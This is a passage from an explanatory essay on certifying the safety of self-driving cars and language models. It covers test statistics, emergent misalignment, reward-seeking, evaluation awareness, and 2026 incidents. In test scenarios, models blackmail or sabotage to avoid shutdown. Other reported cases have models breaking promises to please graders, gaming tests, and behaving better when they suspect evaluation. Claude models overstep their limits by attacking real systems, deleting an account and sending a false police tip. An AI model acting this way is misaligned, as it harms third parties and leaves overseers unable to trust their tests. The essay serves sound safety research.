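The saving depends on justifying the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety monitor, separate from the neural networks, that engineers can verify by conventional means and that can bring the car to a stop. A developer with only a network and a good test score would struggle to justify such a figure. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the original goal, because the partial statement does not distinguish between rates below ε. The method requires many more miles when fatalities have occurred. With 43 on record and the same 90% prior confidence, showing a 20%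 improvement on human drivers would take 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's analysis.

### The driverless-car record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's distance, but Waymo reports fatal crashes together with serious injuries and says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatalities separately.

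Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. The reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Independent researchers have also found a large reduction. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. It used the crash reports that federal rules require from operators of driverless cars. These include minor crashes that few human drivers would report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

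| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result rests on only two crashes, so the 95% range for Waymo's true rate there runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. That range is too wide to show whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human baseline.

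### New software, new cities and the human baseline

The 271 million miles span successive software releases. Waymo pools their results and defends this as normal in vehicle safety research. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but a certificate would have to cover the release now on the road, and for that Waymo relies on a separate safety case. At four million miles a week, a new release would need well over a year to reach 275 million miles, and engineers would probably have replaced it by then.

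Miles driven by the old version are still evidence about the new one if the new one is probably no worse, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further testing it needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for the claim in the earlier example. If engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the engineers started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very ambitious goal, but have only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. A developer who retrains a network would find 99% confidence hard to defend, since retraining can change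 every weight at once.

Strigini proposes building confidence in stages. A developer with 90% prior confidence that accidents are very rare, whose cars have had none so far, can put the chance of no accident over the next stage, five times the distance already driven, at about 94%. If the cars complete that stage without an accident, the longer record justifies a longer next stage. This gives a regulator a rational basis for letting a fleet grow, but it exposes the public to some risk at each stage and assumes that neither the cars nor their surroundings change.

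The choice of human baseline can matter as much as the cars' own record. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the wider urban area, including Oakland, and don't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is a tenth of its own baseline and about half of Teoh and colleagues' baseline, although the two sources also count Waymo's crashes somewhat differently.

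Both baselines include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could do better than both and still be worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans isn't enough to make a car "safe". They add that nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. These caveats don't overturn the finding that the cars crash less. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, calling them safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

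### Rare conditions that a clean record missed

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' rule was to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But cars sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for replies added to the congestion, and Waymo then suspended the service in the area. The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that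 they can proceed more decisively.

The 7,000 successful crossings were not independent trials, so the rule of three can't be used to conclude that a crossing fails at most once in about 2,300. They all took place during one power cut, and the cars that needed help depended on the same overloaded system. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve with methods that treat each car separately. For a claim about city-wide outages, that Saturday counts as a single trial, which the service failed. A crash rate would barely reflect the failure, since the harm came from cars that stood still.

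Other rare conditions have caused more direct danger. Teoh and colleagues recall a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a Waymo competitor. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse, and the company's driverless programme shut down afterwards. Waymo has also recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, according to a headline listed in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). No one could have predicted this from the IIHS study, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the years it covers.

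### Rare failures of language models

A language model can fail on a question it usually answers correctly, so a score of 97% from one try at each question could come from either of two kinds of model. One has a 3% chance of error on every question, so it would answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. The other always fails on the same 3% of questions and answers the rest correctly every time. An operator could reduce the first model's errors by running it several times and taking the most common answer, but this would not reduce the second model's errors.

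Developers also worry about failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. After 1,000 harmless replies to 1,000 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which could still mean millions of failures for a company about to serve billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small sample by measuring probabilities instead of counting passes and failures.

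1. They take a sample of prompts and estimate, for each one, the probability p that the model gives a harmful reply. For a specific harmful text, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model would almost never write it.
2. They look at the prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to forecast record floods, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest prompt rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.
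3. They fit this line to the riskiest prompts in the sample and extend it to the number expected in use.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful reply with probability 10^−12, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10^−6. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If that trend continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of 10^−3, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 3%. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful replies.

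Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when harmful behaviour would appear, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Other researchers estimate the probability of rare outputs from a model's internal activations. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues are useful warnings, but the actual risk can exceed them. The trend may change beyond the sample, and it describes only prompts from the same source. If the sample contained no Portuguese prompts, the riskiest Portuguese prompt could be far more likely to produce harmful behaviour than forecast.

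### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Butler and Finelli use the same formula for the chance that a flight system fails at least once over many inputs. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success, as do a million guesses at one in a million. In both cases the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of none is very close to 1/e, or 37%.

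| Attempts at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The last row applies the rule of three in reverse. After 30,000 clean trials, a tester can certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but at that rate an attacker who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need to run many more trials than the attacker makes attempts. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 1% over m attempts, the failure rate p must be at most about 0.01/m, which takes 300 × m clean trials to demonstrate. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that is 3 million trials.

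Even 3 million clean trials are enough only if the attacker's messages come from the same distribution as the tester's. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the message will usually do better than the formula predicts. The firm can reduce m by blocking a sender after, say, ten suspicious messages. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per message, that sender then has a 0.1% chance of success. The block does not help if the attacker can open new accounts, or buy access to the same model elsewhere and practise on it until a message works.

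## Experiments on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations

When a network passes a test, the result applies only to cases from the same source as the test. To find out how networks behave in other cases, researchers train one in a known way and then put it in a situation the training did not include. Some of these experiments have produced unwanted behaviour, while others have improved a model's behaviour in scenarios very different from its training examples.

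### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier 50 times. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the networks' accuracy averaged about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large.

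The 50 networks got worse by different amounts, whereas pixelation alone should have affected them all about equally. They differed because the training procedure was underspecified, meaning that many different networks do equally well on held-out data and the procedure returns an arbitrary one of them. A network's ordinary test score did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged photographs. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million photographs, was more accurate but had the same weakness. Over 30 training runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.09 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

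D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They compared two of these on how well the predicted probabilities matched the true frequency of disease. The two performed nearly identically on the four camera types in the training data, but differed markedly on a fifth type that neither had been trained on. A hospital that tested one network on the fifth camera type would therefore learn little about how a retrained copy would perform on it, even if both had the same score on ordinary test data.

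### Agents that kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

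A success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but mostly because the coin happened to be in its way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained agent's better dodging.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere. Both fixes depended on knowing that the coin's position was the feature to vary.

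Developers may not know which features to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training was always a yellow line, so nobody could have predicted from the reward whether the agent would follow colour or shape. The email assistant could have the same fault if every confidential message in its training carried a red banner. It might learn to protect messages with red banners, pass every test in which confidential messages had them, and then fail to protect a confidential message without one.

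### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues, who published this finding in 2025, discovered it by accident. They trained models to write code with security holes without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the requests explained that it was for a computer security class, so the code alone was not responsible. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in music.

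The size of the effect depends on details that seem irrelevant. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it by training a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice. Training on 40 examples of good advice then seemed to repair the model, and it resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model. Training on bad advice had little effect on how the model responded to openly harmful requests, so a certifier who tested only such requests would have missed the change.

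In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also tested a popular explanation, that different kinds of harmful training all push a model's internal activity in the same "misalignment direction". The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was only −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, it misbehaved more often. A safeguard derived from one example of emergent misalignment can therefore make another worse.

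Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still alter a model's behaviour, so screening the data does not solve the problem.

### Learning to please the grader

When developers use reinforcement learning on a language model, a grader, often an automated one, scores each answer. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that such training is ambiguous in much the same way as CoinRun's. A model that tries to be helpful can earn the same rewards as one that tries to make people say it is helpful.

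In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how its behaviour changed.

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
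3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

A model will use them more in the first copy if it follows the grader, and more in the second if it follows users. The documents have to describe both parties, because a helpful model that was told only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but failed on three of four evaluations of the user-pleasing model. They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. Preferences between the other parties changed much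 less, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. The documents describe company leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
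|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With a grader that rewards honesty, the late version would look more honest than the early one. But its honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, so a good score would be weak evidence of its honesty in situations where it expected different grading or none. These percentages do not describe the released o3, which had further training. The documents themselves also made the early version break fewer promises in both conditions. The trend was weaker on some programming evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues could not identify why.

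Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests were also more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

More varied training helped in CoinRun, but it may encourage reward-seeking. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if the attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds, but only ten chances if they are spread over 1,000. Working out what the grader wants can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking the dominant strategy even if it is very rare at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues similarly predicted in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December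 2026) that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The o3 results fit this prediction but do not test it, because the versions differed in how much training they had received and nobody varied the mix of tasks separately.

### Training on reasons and character

Other experiments have improved a model's behaviour in situations very different from its training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports several that Anthropic ran on its own models. In the test scenarios, a model works as an agent and can achieve its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. The table gives its rate after different kinds of further training.

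| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the assistant explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

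The last row is the best evidence of carry-over, because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios that resembled the test was less reliable, because it could reduce the measured rate without improving conduct elsewhere. A certifier who relied on that rate would then be misled. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

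In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that the reasons a model learns for a behaviour can determine how it generalises from ambiguous examples. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents about an assistant's tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a love of affordable things, and the other's by a love of America. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these tastes. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport,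 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

A further experiment tested the method on scenarios in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. After training on both explanatory documents and examples of good behaviour, the share of cases in which the model did harm fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on examples that included written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14% respectively. With far more examples, this simpler method matched the full method on Qwen3-32B.

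Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. Both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping the model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while the extra rules reduced it to 12%.

Character training can also teach a numerical preference. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted agents that value an amount of x dollars according to

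u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this preference values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would refuse the gamble if offered a certain $39 instead, and accept it if the certain offer were $37. Four models were trained to behave as if they always had a description of this character in front of them. The training used open-ended situations rather than the benchmark's multiple-choice questions.

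The researchers then changed the form of the decisions, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or requiring the model to act through a tool. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the benchmark. The character-training figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because they come from the best of twelve descriptions. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. All four character-trained models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

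### When later training rewards the opposite

A model's good character has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements persisted through further reinforcement learning, but the later training rewarded harmless behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a harder test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, to follow a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules.

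In the first experiment, the researchers rewarded a character-trained model for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. Halfway through training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for a model without character training. By the end, the two rates were about the same. Rewarding the model for following its constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the final rate was still 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well, so the initial resistance did not come from that rule in particular.

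The character-trained model's written reasoning also included an argument that its rules did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model. Explaining the rules made little difference here, in contrast to the result from Li, Wichers and colleagues. But this was a poor test of whether good reasons would work better, because the explanation was odd and derived the rule against harm from America's interest in leading AI.

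In the second experiment, character training did not stop the model from learning to cheat on programming tasks, but the model still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike those used in the training. Khursheed and colleagues cite one earlier case in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly during further training in other abilities, and another in which a small fraction of conflicting data erased what a model had learned about its values. Anthropic has used AI agents to develop alignment training, with early success, but did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

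### Whether anyone predicted the results

Behaviour carried over well when training ruled out the wrong lessons, either with varied examples, as in CoinRun, or with explanations, as in the cheese experiment. It carried over badly when a wrong lesson earned the same reward, or when later training rewarded the opposite behaviour. These findings are useful to developers but easier to apply in hindsight. In CoinRun, for example, developers would have had to think of the coin's position as a possible wrong lesson before they knew to vary it.

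Some researchers predicted their results. Li, Wichers and colleagues chose a value for each copy of their model to learn, and each copy learned it. Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to make models more sensitive to the grader, and it did. Both groups predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

Li, Dai and colleagues made more detailed predictions about emergent misalignment. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the harmful training data. After the harmful training, prompts closer to the data tended to produce more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance increased. This somewhat overstates the correlation, because it averages the answers to groups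 of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer of each network that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. A certifier could use such a ranking to decide which prompts to test first, but not to determine how often the model misbehaves on any of them.

Other results surprised the researchers. Kutasov and colleagues did not expect thousands of examples of good behaviour to make so little difference. Small changes in how they prepared the data also had large effects. When they left out a step in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%. They acknowledge that gaps in their understanding make it harder to predict how the methods will work in new settings. In the risk-aversion experiments, the Gemma models learned the intended character more readily than the Qwen models, as measured on the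 benchmark. But when the format changed, character training beat direct training only on the Qwen models.

A certifier would need a forecast, with a margin of error, of how often the email assistant will break its rule after the merger, before anyone has tested it on the new mail. The certifier would also need to know how often similar forecasts had been right for other models. Developers could start building that record by publishing numerical forecasts before they run each set of held-out tests.

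## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

A forecast of test results is useful to a certifier only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests. A language model, unlike a lift cable, may be able to tell that someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. It processes everything the tester gives it, and test material often has recognisable features. In a test of the email assistant, the inbox might contain only twelve messages, all from invented companies, and one of them might offer an unusually tempting reason to forward a confidential file.

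Suppose the assistant suspects a test in a share s of test cases. It breaks its rule at rate b when it suspects a test and at rate a when it does not. Testers will then measure

measured rate = s × b + (1 − s) × a

If an assistant suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. In ordinary use, where the assistant rarely suspects a test, the rate will be close to 5%. Running more tests would only measure the 1% more precisely. If the assistant suspects every test, the results contain no information about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

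Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "alignment" to mean that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than it would in use, so the test understates the danger. But a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if real people could be hurt, and then the test overstates the danger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the two suspicions separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

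### How common awareness is

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues carried out the first large study of evaluation awareness. They showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which came from tests. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works, or ask it afterwards what the task was for. These methods can give very different results. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When AISI asked the model afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of the model's answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have recognised the test earlier without writing it down. Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's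 abilities and risks, describes the model's evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision, where a certifier would most want a reliable result. Anthropic declined to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on one set of extreme scenarios because the model so often identified them as tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

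Models seem to behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected a test, an effect that Anthropic called moderate, as Upstox reports. Anthropic did not think the effect had kept its testers from finding important problems. Comparing runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it did not gives only weak evidence that suspicion changed its behaviour, because the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways too. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported causal evidence that models break rules covertly less often when they are aware of an alignment test than when they are not.

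Models differ even more in how often they believe they are in a simulation. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the others in fewer than 10%. These statements were correct, but models also mistake real work for a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its own internal traffic.

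### Different dispositions, identical results

Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the problem mathematically in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. A model's next action a depends on the conversation so far, h, and on z, any information correlated with being in a test. Its disposition is the full set of probabilities π(a | h, z), including those for situations nobody tests. Two dispositions are indistinguishable under a test if every possible set of results is as likely under one as under the other.

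Suppose assistant A never forwards confidential mail. Assistant B never does so when z indicates a test, but otherwise forwards it to anyone who gives a plausible reason. If every test carries the signal, A and B produce identical results. Bayes' rule shows what a certifier can learn from them:

odds of A against B after testing = odds before testing × (probability of the results under A ÷ probability of the results under B)

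The two probabilities are equal, so the odds do not change however many tests the certifier runs. The certifier may have good reasons to think B unlikely, but those reasons have to come from something other than the tests.

Besides awareness, this result requires that the tests share a signal that is missing in use, and that the model can act on that signal. If 10% of the tests lacked the signal and B failed all of those, 50 tests would expose B with a probability of 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%.

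Santos-Grueiro built such a model by giving Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, ordinary further training. It complied perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit, but not when the prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly. This shows that such models can exist and are easy to make, but not that developers produce them by accident. The model also doesn't need a strategy to behave this way. It may simply have learned to be careful with prompts in a certain style, which would look the same as a strategy during the test.

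A failed test is still good evidence of a fault. Santos-Grueiro concludes that interpreting a passed test requires information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, such as signs in its internal activity of awareness of being tested. Testers could expose behaviour that depends on this awareness if they could make a test that looks like ordinary use. That makes it slightly easier to detect than the planted behaviour that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, where cryptography hides the trigger.

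### What Anthropic's tests missed

In its pre-release assessment, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all earlier Claude models. But it warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then reached a security company's live database. In another, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data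 and deleted an account.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

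Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In replays from the original transcript, it acted against the company in about 69% of runs. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only how real the company looked would have missed the effect of telling the model that access was not permitted.

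Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Its auditors had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

The tests also gave little warning about a training decision that Anthropic now regards as a mistake. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one version's training included exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. After the incidents, Anthropic built scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and scored the models' reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version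 trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8.

Once testers knew what to look for, they could find similar behaviour before a release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

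The best-known case involved a simple task. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what Claude did on a page about an unsolved killing, which had a form for sending information to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

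Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Claude could have passed a test of each prohibition and still sent the tip, because whoever wrote the list had not imagined this case. Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that Claude receives ambiguous and impossible tasks every day.

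### One incident, two conclusions

AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident, which came to light on 28 July 2026 when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of models' hacking abilities. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project unconnected with the test. The project's developers rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

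AISI and Anthropic shared their findings and published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions, out of 43. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed about why newer models did better (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

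Both replayed the case with other models. According to Brinsa, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time in Anthropic's replay, while newer Claude models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubts that the models' awareness of being tested explains the difference.

AISI's replay also examined what the models appeared to know:

1. The researchers took the summary of progress that Mythos 5 was working from just before the attack.
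2. They added up to 16 facts which showed that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let each model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

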